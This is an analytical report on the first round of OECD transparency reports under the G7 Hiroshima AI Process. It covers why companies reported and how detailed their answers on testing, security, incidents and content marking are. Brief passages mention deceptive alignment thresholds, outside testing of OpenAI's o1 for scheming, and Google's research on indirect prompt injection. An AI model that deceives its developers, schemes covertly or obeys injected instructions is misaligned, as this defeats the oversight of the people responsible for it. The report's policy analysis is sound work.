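The rule also excludes organisations from some countries whose governments support the Hiroshima process. Governments endorse the process through the HAIP Friends Group, which had 57 countries when Bogen and her co-authors wrote. Of these, they counted 13 whose organisations could not report: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus are doubtful cases because they belong to the European Union, which has signed up to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. Indonesia and Thailand are applying to join the OECD, and membership would make their organisations eligible.

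Bogen and colleagues recommend opening the scheme to every country in the Friends Group. This would add little work for the OECD, since its staff do not assess the answers. The United Arab Emirates probably has the strongest case, since it has its own developers of large models.

### Whom the researchers interviewed

The best evidence on why companies reported is the interview study by Ema and colleagues. In April and May 2025, they interviewed one or two people by video from each of 11 companies: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank from Japan, and Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce from the United States. Most interviewees had drafted their company's report, but for a few companies the researchers spoke only to someone at the Japanese branch.

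Each company got about 30 to 45 minutes. The researchers asked whom the company was writing for, what it found useful, how outsiders might verify the information, and what would encourage others to take part. Some interviews did not cover every question. The interviewees spoke as individuals, and the researchers promised not to attribute answers to them. But some sessions included several companies because of scheduling problems, and people may have been less frank about their motives in front of competitors.

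On 3 June, the researchers presented their findings at a meeting at the University of Tokyo. Most of the interviewees came, along with academics, Japanese government officials and staff from Japan's AI Safety Institute. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. Some participants objected strongly to a sample ranking of the reports, which a later section covers.

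The researchers also contacted the other eight of the first 19 organisations, but could not interview them, in some cases because nobody replied. The eight were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Data Privacy and AI, Fayston, KYP.ai, MGOIT, TELUS and West Lake. The 11 companies in the study were all large and either Japanese or American, and before the scheme opened they had all pledged to report. The study includes none of the small organisations that reported, and nobody from a company that had decided against reporting.

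### Five audiences and what companies wanted from them

Ema and her co-authors found that companies wrote for five audiences and that their motives depended on the audience, but did not report how many companies wrote for each.

Some companies wrote their reports for international bodies such as the OECD and the G7. They wanted to be visible in discussions about AI governance and to show that they were in line with emerging international norms. Some also hoped governments would connect the framework to national laws to reduce companies' overall reporting.

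Others wrote for their home governments and regulators, to earn officials' trust, show they were ready for future oversight, and influence the rules. This motive was timely in Japan, where parliament passed an AI law on 28 May 2025, around the time the interviews ended.

Companies that sell to other businesses often wrote for customers and technical partners. A customer choosing an AI supplier may want to know how the supplier tests its models and who is responsible if something goes wrong. These companies expected engineers and compliance officers to read their reports, which tend to be more technical. Some were not used to explaining these subjects to the general public.

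Companies that write their reports for the general public aim instead to build trust and improve their brand, and they try to use plain language and familiar examples. Ema and colleagues include shareholders and job-seeking students in this audience.

The last audience was the company's own employees. Many interviewees valued the reporting work because it made departments talk to one another and agree on how they manage AI.

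One report can hardly serve all these readers well, because a compliance officer wants details of a testing procedure that a student looking for a job does not. Ema and colleagues therefore propose that each organisation name its main audience at the start of its report. This would take almost no effort and would help readers judge whether an answer is short because the organisation has little to say or because it was writing for non-specialists.

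### Motives outside the interviews

Public statements by organisations that the researchers did not interview give some further evidence of motives. In a statement of 30 April 2025, TELUS (2025) connected its work on AI with Canada's G7 presidency that year and with its role in the B7, the forum through which business groups advise the G7. Infosys says it was invited to take part because of its strength in AI governance, and that its participation will help governments and regulated companies adopt AI with more confidence. Those governments and companies are also potential customers of Infosys. Companies rarely give unflattering reasons in public, but these statements fit the motives that Ema and colleagues found.

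The smallest organisations also wanted to get noticed. Fayston Preparatory School uses its report to invite the OECD and G7 bodies to help test and expand its plan. Bogen and colleagues found that some smaller developers used their reports to show off their expertise in compliance and gain visibility. A tiny consultancy gets cheap publicity from appearing in the same official list as Google and Microsoft, and that publicity is probably worth more to the consultancy than to either of them.

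Japanese companies also had encouragement from their government, which had started the Hiroshima process and wanted it to succeed. The responsible ministry has published a Japanese guide with advice on each section of the questionnaire. At an event in Tokyo in November 2025, Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the ministry who had helped to lead the process, said that participants at an OECD meeting in Paris had praised the growing number of Japanese companies taking part (Tokyo College, 2026). He said the aim was for companies to earn trust through voluntary reporting and for that trust to bring them business.

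One person Ema and colleagues interviewed thought the framework could become a powerful incentive for companies if shareholders and institutional investors came to value it. But several interviewees said people inside and outside their companies did not yet understand why the framework mattered.

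## What the reports say about managing AI risks

On 25 September 2025, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito's analysis of the first 20 reports. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* condenses it into ten findings for general readers. The analysis relies on the organisations' own accounts, which the OECD does not verify. For example, the finding that organisations use secure testing environments is based on their own statements that they do.

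The OECD gives no counts for its ten findings, only phrases such as "many organisations", "most organisations" and "a small number". The 20 organisations that reported range from Google to a school with no AI system, so it matters which ones make up the "most". Several findings also describe a trend, such as "Investment in AI safety is growing". A first round of reports is weak evidence for a trend because there is no earlier round to compare it with, and the questionnaire has no question about spending. The OECD also runs the scheme and wants it to succeed. It calls the framework "a quiet but significant revolution in AI governance", which is a stronger claim than the findings support.

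Four large developers, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, filed reports between 15 and 18 April 2025. The reports, all titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, give specific examples of what the OECD describes in general terms, although Anthropic's mostly refers readers to its Transparency Hub, a website where the company collects its safety information. The OECD's findings do not cover Amazon's later report, which deals mainly with its Nova models.

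### Risk classification and capability thresholds

The OECD found that large technology firms concentrate on systemic risks, which could affect a whole society, and have more advanced methods for assessing them. Smaller developers concentrate on what could go wrong in a specific application, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). Their products probably explain much of this difference, since a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could affect an election in a way that a tool for sorting invoices could not.

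OpenAI describes two systems side by side. One is the kind of risk register that a bank might keep. Staff sort risks by type (compliance, security, reputational or operational), estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, and then decide whether it is acceptable, needs reducing or is unacceptable. The other is the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds for the most dangerous abilities. Google and Microsoft have similar documents:

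| Company | Document | Thresholds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | "High" and "Critical" capability | At High, sufficient safeguards before release; at Critical, sufficient safeguards before further development |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | Critical Capability Levels for misuse and for deceptive alignment | Against misuse, security for the weights and safeguards in deployment; against deception, possibly automated monitoring |
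| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Low, medium, high or critical risk in three tracked capabilities | At high or critical, further review and safeguards before release; a pause if Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough |

Deceptive alignment means that a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Microsoft tracks three capabilities: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with highly disruptive cyberattacks, and doing expert-level work alone, including AI research.

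Google reports that it sets an "alert threshold" because a model could reach a dangerous level of capability between two rounds of testing. The threshold is meant to show that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round. Testers also give the model extra tools and software to measure what people will probably be able to build with it. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or adjust the alert threshold.

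The questionnaire never mentions biological weapons, but Microsoft and OpenAI both brought them up in their first answers. In its answers on testing, Google gives self-proliferation (models that spread copies of themselves), hacking, child safety and persuasion as examples of the risks it evaluates. Biological weapons are not among these examples, but Google may still test for them.

Readers could already find all three frameworks on the companies' websites. Microsoft had published its framework in February 2025 to fulfil a promise it and 15 other AI organisations made in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of such documents, lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds. Four of the nine (G42, Magic, Meta and xAI) filed no report with the OECD in 2025. The policies are a better source for studying thresholds than the OECD reports because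 they cover more companies and contain the thresholds themselves.

### Layers of safeguards

The OECD found that organisations combine several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. They filter harmful material out of training data, train the model further to improve its behaviour, and screen its outputs. They also test new systems in secure environments and release them in stages.

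Google releases products in stages, first to its own employees, then to trusted outside testers, and then to a small share of users. It also phases releases by country and language, and requires extra testing before it offers a product to people under 18. OpenAI says it uses several layers of safeguards because filtering the training data cannot deal with harms that depend on context. It finds that most effective safeguards come after the initial training.

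Microsoft's report gives the best account of safeguards in a particular product. It describes Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the "impression" section of a radiology report, which summarises the important findings for other doctors. During an internal review, the product team identified the main danger as a draft that does not match the radiologist's findings. The team then worked out how to measure several kinds of mismatch, such as invented findings, omitted findings and missing body locations.

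Microsoft left the feature off by default and required a radiologist to sign off each draft before it entered a patient's record. In a private trial, more than 100 radiologists used it on 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. These figures show how useful radiologists found the drafts, but not how often they approved a wrong one. Even so, this account is far more informative than a general statement that humans review the output.

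The three companies that answered at length on copyright, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, all say they respect instructions in robots.txt, a file that website owners can use to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone. OpenAI also filters out sites that it has identified as hosting pirated material. Microsoft argues in its answer that copyright law gives owners no basis for preventing AI training on publicly available works, which many rights holders dispute. This information was already public, since the opt-out works only if website owners know about it.

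### Security of model weights

The common security practices the OECD lists include penetration testing, real-time monitoring and "zero-trust" networks, which check every access request, even from inside the company. OpenAI lets only people whose roles require it access unreleased model weights, and has an outside firm, SpecterOps, simulate attacks on its systems. Microsoft encrypts weights in storage and in transit, and adds stricter controls for highly capable models.

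Three companies, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, clearly answered the question on insider threats, while Anthropic answered with a link to its website. Each of the three has a dedicated team for these threats, and when Microsoft's testers simulate an attack, they assume the attacker already has an insider's access.

Most of this was already public in outline. OpenAI refers readers to its earlier blog posts for the technical details, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that 11 companies' policies include security for model weights. The reports are still useful here because they put answers to the same question in one place.

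The OECD adds that a few organisations are looking into security problems related to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI is evidently one of them, since it writes that it adapts its controls "as we move closer to AGI".

### What companies publish, and for whom

The OECD found that what an organisation publishes depends on its customers. Companies that serve consumers publish system cards, model cards (which are similar), and general reports about their practices. Companies that sell to other businesses disclose information mainly in their contracts.

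OpenAI, a clear example of a consumer-facing company, lists 12 system cards and addenda, from the image generator DALL·E 2 to GPT-4.5. It says it typically publishes one when a release advances the frontier or brings new kinds of risk. Anthropic goes further and promises a card or an addendum with every model release. These documents were already public, but the reports add the companies' statements of when they publish them, which outsiders can compare with later releases.

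Microsoft sells to both groups and publishes different documents for each type of product. It publishes model cards for the models it trains, and questions and answers for users of its applications. For the platform services that other companies build on, it has published 40 "Transparency Notes" since 2019, which describe what a service is for, what it can do and where it fails. But the note for Smart Impression, which helps to summarise patients' scans, is not on Microsoft's website for patients to read. It goes only to customers, and to prospective customers who ask for it.

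The finding that some suppliers say they disclose information to customers through contracts is one of the more useful in the OECD's analysis. Anyone can count system cards, but contracts are usually private, so a business supplier with little on its website may be telling its customers a great deal or almost nothing. The reports do not make the contracts public, so outsiders still cannot judge how good the information is.

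Even companies that publish many documents are guarded about training data. OpenAI describes its sources only "at a high level", to balance disclosure against protecting trade secrets, and Microsoft calls the information in its model cards high-level. Google refers readers to its model cards and technical reports.

### Who makes decisions inside the company

According to the OECD, organisations are building AI oversight into their existing structures through specialist teams, committees and board supervision. The questionnaire has no question about boards, but OpenAI and Microsoft both described their boards' roles.

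At OpenAI, a group of senior leaders from different departments reviews safety tests before a major launch and makes recommendations to management. A board committee oversees the company's risk decisions. In some circumstances, a Deployment Safety Board set up with Microsoft also reviews launches. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviews early safety assessments of new capabilities, and its decisions inform releases. Neither company explains what happens when one of these bodies objects and the product team wants to go ahead.

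Microsoft gives the most numbers. Its employees must notify a central office of any "sensitive use" of AI, meaning one that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. In 2024 they submitted 396 cases, 77% of them involving generative AI, and more came from health and life sciences than from any other field. Microsoft sensibly warns against treating a rising number of cases as a success in itself. It does not say how many of these cases it rejected, which would better indicate how strict its reviews are.

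These figures may have been new to the public. Microsoft told the OECD in April that its annual report on responsible AI would follow the next month, but the report came out on 20 June 2025, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft’s 2025 Responsible AI Report Shows Deeper Governance and Global Reach*. Some of the text Microsoft gave the OECD probably came from a draft of another document, because it refers to a "Section 5D" and section 5 of the questionnaire has only two questions. If so, readers of the OECD's website saw material early that Microsoft was going to publish anyway.

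Anthropic wrote only a few answers of its own, including one about staff training. When they join, all employees learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its capability thresholds. They also hear regular updates at company-wide meetings.

### How companies handle incidents

Microsoft's incident process is the easiest to follow. After each incident, staff write a review and list the repairs needed, sorted by severity. A dedicated team tracks short- and medium-term repairs until they are finished, and long-term ones go into engineers' normal work for future releases. When Microsoft confirms a problem in one AI service, it also opens cases for other services that use similar models.

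Microsoft then says that all of its "incident-level events" in 2024 involved people deliberately misusing its products or trying to get around their security, and that none came from a malfunction or from ordinary, harmless use. This is useful but hard to interpret, because it appears in a passage on security incidents and Microsoft does not explain how serious a problem must be to count. Microsoft might not have counted, for example, a case in which a chatbot gave an ordinary user bad medical advice.

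Microsoft also describes a case already public through court filings. A group had collected customers' login details from public websites, used them to get into AI services, altered what the services could do, and resold the access with instructions for producing harmful and illicit content. Microsoft sued, and a court order let it seize a website the group relied on.

The OECD sees "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures", but the examples from the largest developers are more modest. OpenAI shares information "occasionally" through public posts, and more often directly with customers, partners and industry groups. Google links to one example on its blog and to the status page for its cloud services. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic mention an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying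 new capabilities. That could well make their models safer, but the public does not see what they exchange.

### Marking AI-generated content

Most organisations use their product design and usage policies to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The notice can be as simple as a line under a chat window. Anthropic, for example, uses notices at sign-up, reminders during conversations that its Claude models can make mistakes, and disclaimers in its terms of service.

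Fewer organisations mark the content itself. The OECD found that watermarks, cryptographic signatures and content credentials "remain limited beyond some large firms". Content credentials are signed metadata attached to a file to record how it was made or edited. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), in which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft take part.

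OpenAI adds these credentials to images and videos from its generators. It also puts an inaudible watermark in audio from its Voice Engine and a visible one on videos from Sora. OpenAI lists no marking for text, which is most of what ChatGPT produces. Google's watermarking tool, SynthID, covers text as well as images, audio and video from its Gemini app, and Google has released the text version for other developers.

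Both companies admit that the technology has limits. OpenAI writes that credentials depend on adoption by many organisations, since a label is of little use if the site showing the picture does not display it. Google calls the technology "still nascent and case-specific".

Here too, the largest companies had already made their practices public. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), published two months before Google's submission to the OECD, covers provenance technology, red teaming and security controls. The OECD reports are more informative about the other companies. A company that doesn't watermark its content has no reason to say so on its website, but it has to answer question 5b, and the OECD concluded from the answers that adoption is limited.

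### Safety research and social projects

Organisations told the OECD that they research cybersecurity, bias and fairness, either in-house or with governments, universities and non-profits. Google counts more than 300 papers on responsible AI in its public archives. It also describes a fund, initially of $10 million, that it set up with other members of the Frontier Model Forum to pay independent researchers.

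A staffing figure from Microsoft is the nearest thing to evidence of growth. Its community of employees who work on responsible AI had grown by 33% since its 2024 annual report, to more than 540, and over half of them worked on the subject full-time. The figure is a measure of effort, but it includes people in policy and customer support as well as researchers, and it covers only Microsoft.

The projects in section 7 are mostly in health, education, accessibility and climate. OpenAI's examples are unusually specific because it names its partners. Digital Green, a non-profit, is working with India's agriculture ministry to bring an AI adviser for farmers to 12 states. Kytabu, a Kenyan education company, is testing a learning app in ten schools and hopes to reach all 33,000 schools in the country. Rising Academies offers a mathematics tutor over WhatsApp in Sierra Leone and Ghana.

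OpenAI links to the partners' own websites, so much of this was probably public too, and readers can check the claims. But ten schools out of 33,000 is a pilot, and a list of promising pilots shows little about whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks covered in the other sections.

### The influence of European law

The reports show patterns across many organisations that are harder to find on company websites. The most interesting is the use of European law. The OECD found that organisations draw on the European Union's AI Act, as well as the OECD's own AI principles, when they classify risks. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) interprets the OECD's analysis as a sign that European rules are shaping how companies govern AI outside Europe.

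The "Brussels effect" is the tendency of companies to adopt EU rules across their whole business because one set of rules is simpler than several.

Microsoft's report supports this reading. In 2024 the company wrote new policies for developing and deploying models as part of preparing for new regulation, including the AI Act, and groups from several departments worked out what its teams would need to do. OpenAI lists European guidelines, including their definitions of risk levels, among the frameworks its programmes follow. This evidence is somewhat stronger because the companies raised EU law without being asked about it in the questionnaire.

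It is still only a hint, as Hersey's title puts it. Both companies sell in Europe and have to follow the law there, whatever they do elsewhere. American guidance is at least as prominent in the reports. OpenAI and Google say they follow the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and Microsoft commented on drafts of it. Google does not mention the AI Act in its answers on classifying risks and on governance.

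### Weak contact with civil society

The OECD found that organisations commonly work with universities and governments, but their engagement with civil society is "less developed". Question 3b lists civil society among the groups an organisation might share its risk evaluation results with, so every organisation could have described any such contact there.

The large developers work with non-profits. OpenAI has partnered with Thorn on child safety and with Common Sense Media on guidance for families, and it has had the independent testing groups METR and Apollo examine its models. Google works with the Partnership on AI, whose members include civil society groups. But in its answer to question 3b, Microsoft mainly points to public documents and doesn't name any group it discusses the results with.

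Publishing a document is a poor substitute for that discussion. A patients' organisation could tell Microsoft which errors in Smart Impression's radiology summaries would do the most harm, but it would first have to know about the product, and the product's Transparency Note goes to customers.

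## How detailed the answers are: links, general statements and missing facts

In question 1c, the OECD asks organisations to describe how they test whether a model or system is fit to leave development. Any serious developer can answer this in detail, so the answers are a fair test of how detailed the reports are. The table compares the answers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and MGOIT, a Romanian software firm with fewer than ten employees.

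| Organisation | Approximate length | Models it names as tested | Outside testers it names | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20 words | None | None | None |
| MGOIT | 150 words | None | None | None |
| OpenAI | 330 words | GPT-4o, o1 | METR, Apollo, the US and UK AI safety institutes | Number of testers, their languages and countries |
| Google | 400 words | None | None | None |
| Microsoft | 500 words | None | None | Popularity of a testing tool |

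None of the five gives a test result here, or a result that would hold back a release. (OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do have thresholds for the most dangerous abilities, but they describe them under 1a.)

OpenAI gives readers the most detail. More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, tested GPT-4o before its launch. They had access to successive versions of the model for several months. For the later model o1, Apollo tested for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend, and METR tested how well the model could work alone and do AI research. OpenAI links to the system cards for both models, so readers can look up the details, and METR or Apollo could object if OpenAI had misdescribed their work. But OpenAI chose these examples itself, and readers do not learn whether every model gets months of outside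 testing or what OpenAI changed in response to the findings.

Google explains its testing methods clearly but does not describe how it applied them to any particular model. It distinguishes evaluations, which mainly test for known risks, from red teaming, which can also find unknown ones. One of its teams imitates real attackers, using intelligence from Google's threat analysts, and another looks for weaknesses in AI products before launch. Google has also trained AI agents to attack its other AI systems and used them to study indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read. After a launch, Google repeats some tests and checks whether a problem in one product has also appeared in others.

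An outsider can check the public parts of Google's answer, such as the hacking events and the research on prompt injection, but not the central claim that test results help "inform launch decisions", because Google gives no example of a bad result delaying or changing a launch. In its answer on outside experts (1f), Google says that "a government body" helped to test Gemini 1.5 but does not name the body.

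Events that month show how much a general answer can leave out. On 9 April 2025, nine days before Google filed its report, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the magazine that some major labs were failing to publish safety reports in step with their releases, although they had promised to follow the Hiroshima code. Google later published a six-page card, which Bankston called "meager", according to Fortune, partly because it lacked important results such as those from red teaming. Google's answer to 1c does not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the question did not require it to.

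Microsoft wrote the longest of the five answers. In its tests, people attack a system by hand, software tries many variations on their attacks, and AI tools measure risks on a large scale. The team that built a product usually does the manual testing, but if Microsoft has designated the product as high-risk, its AI Red Team does it instead. That team was formed in 2018 and is independent of the product teams. Microsoft explains who does the testing but does not say how many products count as high-risk or give an example of one that failed. Its only figures concern PyRIT, a red-teaming tool it released in February 2024, which had more than 2,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Anyone can check that number, but it measures the tool's popularity with other developers.

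MGOIT's report lists eight kinds of testing, from simulated attacks to privacy checks, and names tools such as SHAP, LIME and AI Fairness 360. But it does not say which system the firm tested, when, or what the results were, so readers cannot check its claims about testing. The firm also presents SHAP and LIME as automated fairness tests, but they are tools for estimating which inputs most influenced a model's output.

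Elsewhere, MGOIT reports quarterly security reviews, a bug bounty, a programme that detects insider threats from patterns of behaviour, and a dedicated response team. That would be a lot for a company with fewer than ten people. Its answer on how it handles vulnerabilities and incidents (2h) is blank in the published report, although OECD staff are supposed to check that every question has an answer.

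### Where Anthropic's links lead

Anthropic's answer to 1c refers the reader to its Transparency Hub. In total, 32 of its 39 answers only direct the reader to other pages, without stating any fact about the company. Of these, 28 refer to the hub alone, and four (2e, 2f, 3c and 4h) add another Anthropic page, such as its Privacy Center.

Of the remaining seven answers, 1d is just "yes". Only the answers on staff training (4b) and on telling users that they are dealing with AI (5a) are complete without a link. Answers 3a, 4a and 4f combine a link with some substance. Under 4a, on governance, Anthropic explains that it is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a public purpose as well as to profit, but it does not answer the part of the question about when it updates its policies. Answer 7c is a link with half a sentence about aligning models with human values. A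 stricter reader could count it as just a link, which would bring the total of such answers to 33.

The ten-page PDF version of the report, Anthropic (2025), shows the addresses behind the links. Nearly all of them lead to the same long web page rather than to the section the answer names. The links in the answers on bias (2d) and copyright (2e) appear to lead to the wrong page, since the answers refer to the hub's "Model Report" but the links open the page on voluntary commitments. The answer on training data (3d) has the right link.

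The closest fixed record of what readers would have found there in April 2025 is a PDF copy of Anthropic's commitments page (Anthropic, 2024). It is dated 19 November 2024 but mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025. Anthropic must therefore have edited the page without changing its date.

In this copy, Anthropic's section for 1c lists nine techniques, including regular evaluations for catastrophic risks, red teaming by staff and outsiders, and tests by METR and the British and American safety institutes. The list is about as informative as Google's answer, and unlike Google, Anthropic names its outside testers. But Anthropic introduces the list with "we may employ the following techniques", so readers cannot tell which ones it used on any particular model. The section contains no results. Readers have to look for those in a system card, such as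 the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic mentions under 2e and 3a but not under 1c.

The answer on security (2g) is worse. It refers to a section called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards", and a reader who sees only that title could easily assume that Anthropic has a programme for detecting insider threats, which the OECD had asked about. The section covers six topics, including supply chains and security features for business customers, but doesn't mention such a programme. The closest thing is in a different section, which says Anthropic protects its models with "two-party controls"; these would make it harder for one employee to act alone. Anthropic may well have a programme, but if it had written its answer in the form, readers could at least have seen that the answer didn't mention one.

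The commitments page still exists, and Anthropic last updated it on 23 July 2026. The list of testing techniques is almost the same, but several other passages that the 2025 report relies on have changed:

| Subject | Saved copy | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on users' data (2f, 3c) | No training by default on prompts or outputs, including those of free users | Customers can opt out of training in their account settings |
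| Capability thresholds (1a) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields |
| Model or system cards (3e) | With each new model release | With each new model family |
| Title of the security section (2g) | "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" | "Cybersecurity Safeguards" |

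The change on users' data matters most, because the default seems to have reversed for at least some customers. Anyone who now follows the privacy link in the April 2025 report will find the 2026 policy and may mistake it for the one that applied in 2025.

The change on system cards shows the advantage of writing an answer in the report itself. Under 3a, Anthropic promises a card or an addendum "with each model release". That promise stays in the published report even if the website changes, so outsiders can compare it with the later wording about model families. The saved copy was already inconsistent on this point, since a passage about child safety limits model cards to new families. The reference to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card is also better than most of the links because it identifies a document about a specific model. Anthropic recommends the Model Report for "the latest information",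 so its contents will change over time.

### The case for linking, and the case against

Anthropic had sensible reasons to answer with links. Its page lists eight sets of voluntary commitments, including the Hiroshima code, and marks which of them each section relates to. Maintaining one page saves Anthropic from writing the same account for every scheme and leaving contradictory versions in different places. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked about whistleblowing, Anthropic referred it to the same page. Links also help readers who want to know what a company does now. Participants in the OECD's pilot had asked for more freedom to use links.

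Bogen and colleagues accept that collecting information on a lasting public page is established practice, but conclude that heavy linking makes it harder to compare organisations and to see how one organisation changes over time. Anthropic's answer on whistleblowing illustrates the second problem. It referred the institute to the section on post-deployment monitoring and added that Anthropic expected to publish more soon. The saved copy of that section contains nothing about whistleblowing, while the July 2026 version describes three channels for employees to raise concerns, one of them anonymous. Readers can't tell from the answer how much of this was on the page when Anthropic answered.

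Changes to linked pages are a more serious problem for a report than for an ordinary web page, because a company attests that its report is accurate at the time of submission. If an answer is a link, the company can later rewrite the text that readers will see.

Companies could avoid most of this with little effort. Bogen and her co-authors advise them to answer in the form itself, even by pasting in text from elsewhere, and to explain briefly what any link contains. The relevant parts of Anthropic's page would have fitted easily into its report. Links to dated copies would also have worked, and Anthropic has put at least two PDF versions of its commitments online.

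### Whether Microsoft's 60 pages contain more facts

Microsoft's report is six times as long as Anthropic's, and some of the extra length is padding. Its first answer begins with several paragraphs of general remarks about the promise of AI and the need for good governance. One of these paragraphs appears twice in a row, so probably nobody read the published text closely.

Other parts give useful detail. Under 1b, Microsoft explains how it automates its tests. One AI model simulates a hostile user in conversation with the system under test, and a second model labels the conversations, following instructions written by human experts. Staff compare the second model's labels with human ones and use the differences to improve its instructions. They then calculate measures of risk from the labelled conversations. In 2024, Microsoft extended these tests to election information and to the copying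 of protected material such as song lyrics, news and recipes. For spoken conversations, it added a step that transcribes the audio.

An engineer at another company could learn something from this, but it omits how often the judge agreed with the human labels. If the judge misses many harmful answers, a low rate of harm in the results means little.

Microsoft's answer on metrics (1e) has a similar gap, as it never names a metric that Microsoft uses. It discusses the weaknesses of AI evaluation well and cites two research papers. It notes, for example, that many standard tests are a poor guide to real-world use and cover fewer languages than the models do. OpenAI names some metrics, such as how often its systems flag outputs and how performance differs between demographic groups. MGOIT lists more, including false positive rates and measures of bias. Neither gives a value for any of them.

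Microsoft does give numbers elsewhere in its report, including its 396 "sensitive use" cases and the results of its radiology trial. The long report therefore does contain facts, but they are mostly about how the company organises its work and about one product. OpenAI's report is half as long but more useful on how the company tests models before release.

### How Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology studied the reports

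A study by Bogen and colleagues, published on 21 January 2026, shows how common these problems are. Its ten authors read the 24 reports then available and earlier analyses of them, and surveyed people who work on AI. They also interviewed people who had helped design the framework, civil society representatives, and staff at major developers and deployers. They do not say how many interviews they held.

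The survey used a convenience sample of 110 people who chose to respond, so its percentages do not describe the AI field as a whole. Each person saw 8 to 20 questions, depending on whether they knew the framework and whether their organisation had reported. Bogen and colleagues print all 23 questions in an appendix, and about half are multiple-choice. Several are about whether the reports are useful and what information is missing, but none is about a particular company's report. The findings on how detailed the reports are must therefore rest mainly on the researchers' own reading of them.

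The authors disclose donations to Brookings from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They also disclose that one author, Joshua Meltzer, had left Brookings and was working on AI policy at Amazon Web Services by the time the study came out. They state that donations did not influence their findings, and they do criticise large developers, though without naming them. They do name TELUS Digital and the consultancy Data Privacy and AI when discussing organisations that some questions didn't suit.

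Bogen and colleagues found that a third of the reports made extensive use of links. They do not define "extensive", so another team might get a different number. Some organisations used links to add detail to their answers, while others gave links instead of answering. Large companies with many public documents tended to link the most, while smaller organisations more often wrote their answers out.

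About a third of the reports also referred readers back to the organisation's own earlier answers, partly because the questionnaire covers some subjects more than once. OpenAI, for example, reasonably answered the question on outside experts (1f) by referring to 1c, where it had already named them. Google's answer on how test results lead to action (2b) was less helpful. It repeated two sentences from 1c almost word for word and then sent the reader back to 1c, which contains no example of a specific change that followed from a test.

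According to Bogen and her co-authors, organisations described their red teaming and safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores on standard tests, which would help outsiders judge whether the measures work. Companies tended to say that they had privacy policies but said little about matters such as how they obscure personal details in training data. The researchers found even less detail on who is responsible for risks and how companies reduce them.

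Most organisations also failed to distinguish clearly between what they already do and what they are planning or trying out. Anthropic's commitments page blurs the two in its introduction, which says the page describes how the company is "meeting and working towards" its commitments. Microsoft does better under 1b, where it puts planned improvements to testing in separate paragraphs that begin with "Looking ahead". The distinction is easy to make, and customers need it to know whether a safeguard exists yet.

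### Large companies that write little, and small ones that advertise

Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny "may paradoxically provide less granular information" than their resources would allow. Such companies can instead refer readers to documents they manage themselves. Anthropic fits this description very well. OpenAI fits it only in part, because its answers contain real detail as well as many links. Microsoft, whose report runs to 60 pages, hardly fits it.

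A company that has attracted scrutiny for years has usually published policies and system cards already and gains little by repeating them, so its report can be thin. A thin report from Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that the company does little about risk. It is harder to interpret a thin report from a small firm, which may have published nothing else.

Bogen and her co-authors found that smaller developers often described their technical strengths in detail but said little about how they govern their work, and that some mixed useful information with promotion.

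West Lake is the clearest example. Nineteen of its 39 answers contain one of two stock paragraphs. The first, used in 11 answers, mentions "over 50 partners and clients" and the organisation's roots in Silicon Valley. In the second, used in eight, West Lake says it invests a "huge amount of funds every year" in AI research. Its whole answer to the long question on security is the first paragraph. On testing, it wrote only that it uses its own equipment for small models and its clients' for large ones.

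Data Privacy and AI submitted the shortest report, at nine pages, but it is much more candid. Asked whether it shares information about incidents, it answered "not at the moment". It described its part in joint safety research as "in children's shoes", a literal translation of a German phrase meaning "in its infancy". Under 1c, it explained that it is a consultancy and refers to testing tools such as Orthrus, from a company called AI & Partners. In another answer, it disclosed that it contributes to that company's reports. The report contains little about AI systems, but readers can at least tell what the consultancy does and does not do.

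### Why so much is missing

The wording of the questions explains some of the gaps. The OECD asked only how organisations test, which is probably why none of the five in the comparison gave results. The wording can't explain why OpenAI named its outside testers and Google did not, because all five answered the same question. West Lake answered 3c, 3d and 3e with the single word "Yes". These are among the six questions that have neither a yes/no box nor a request for more detail.

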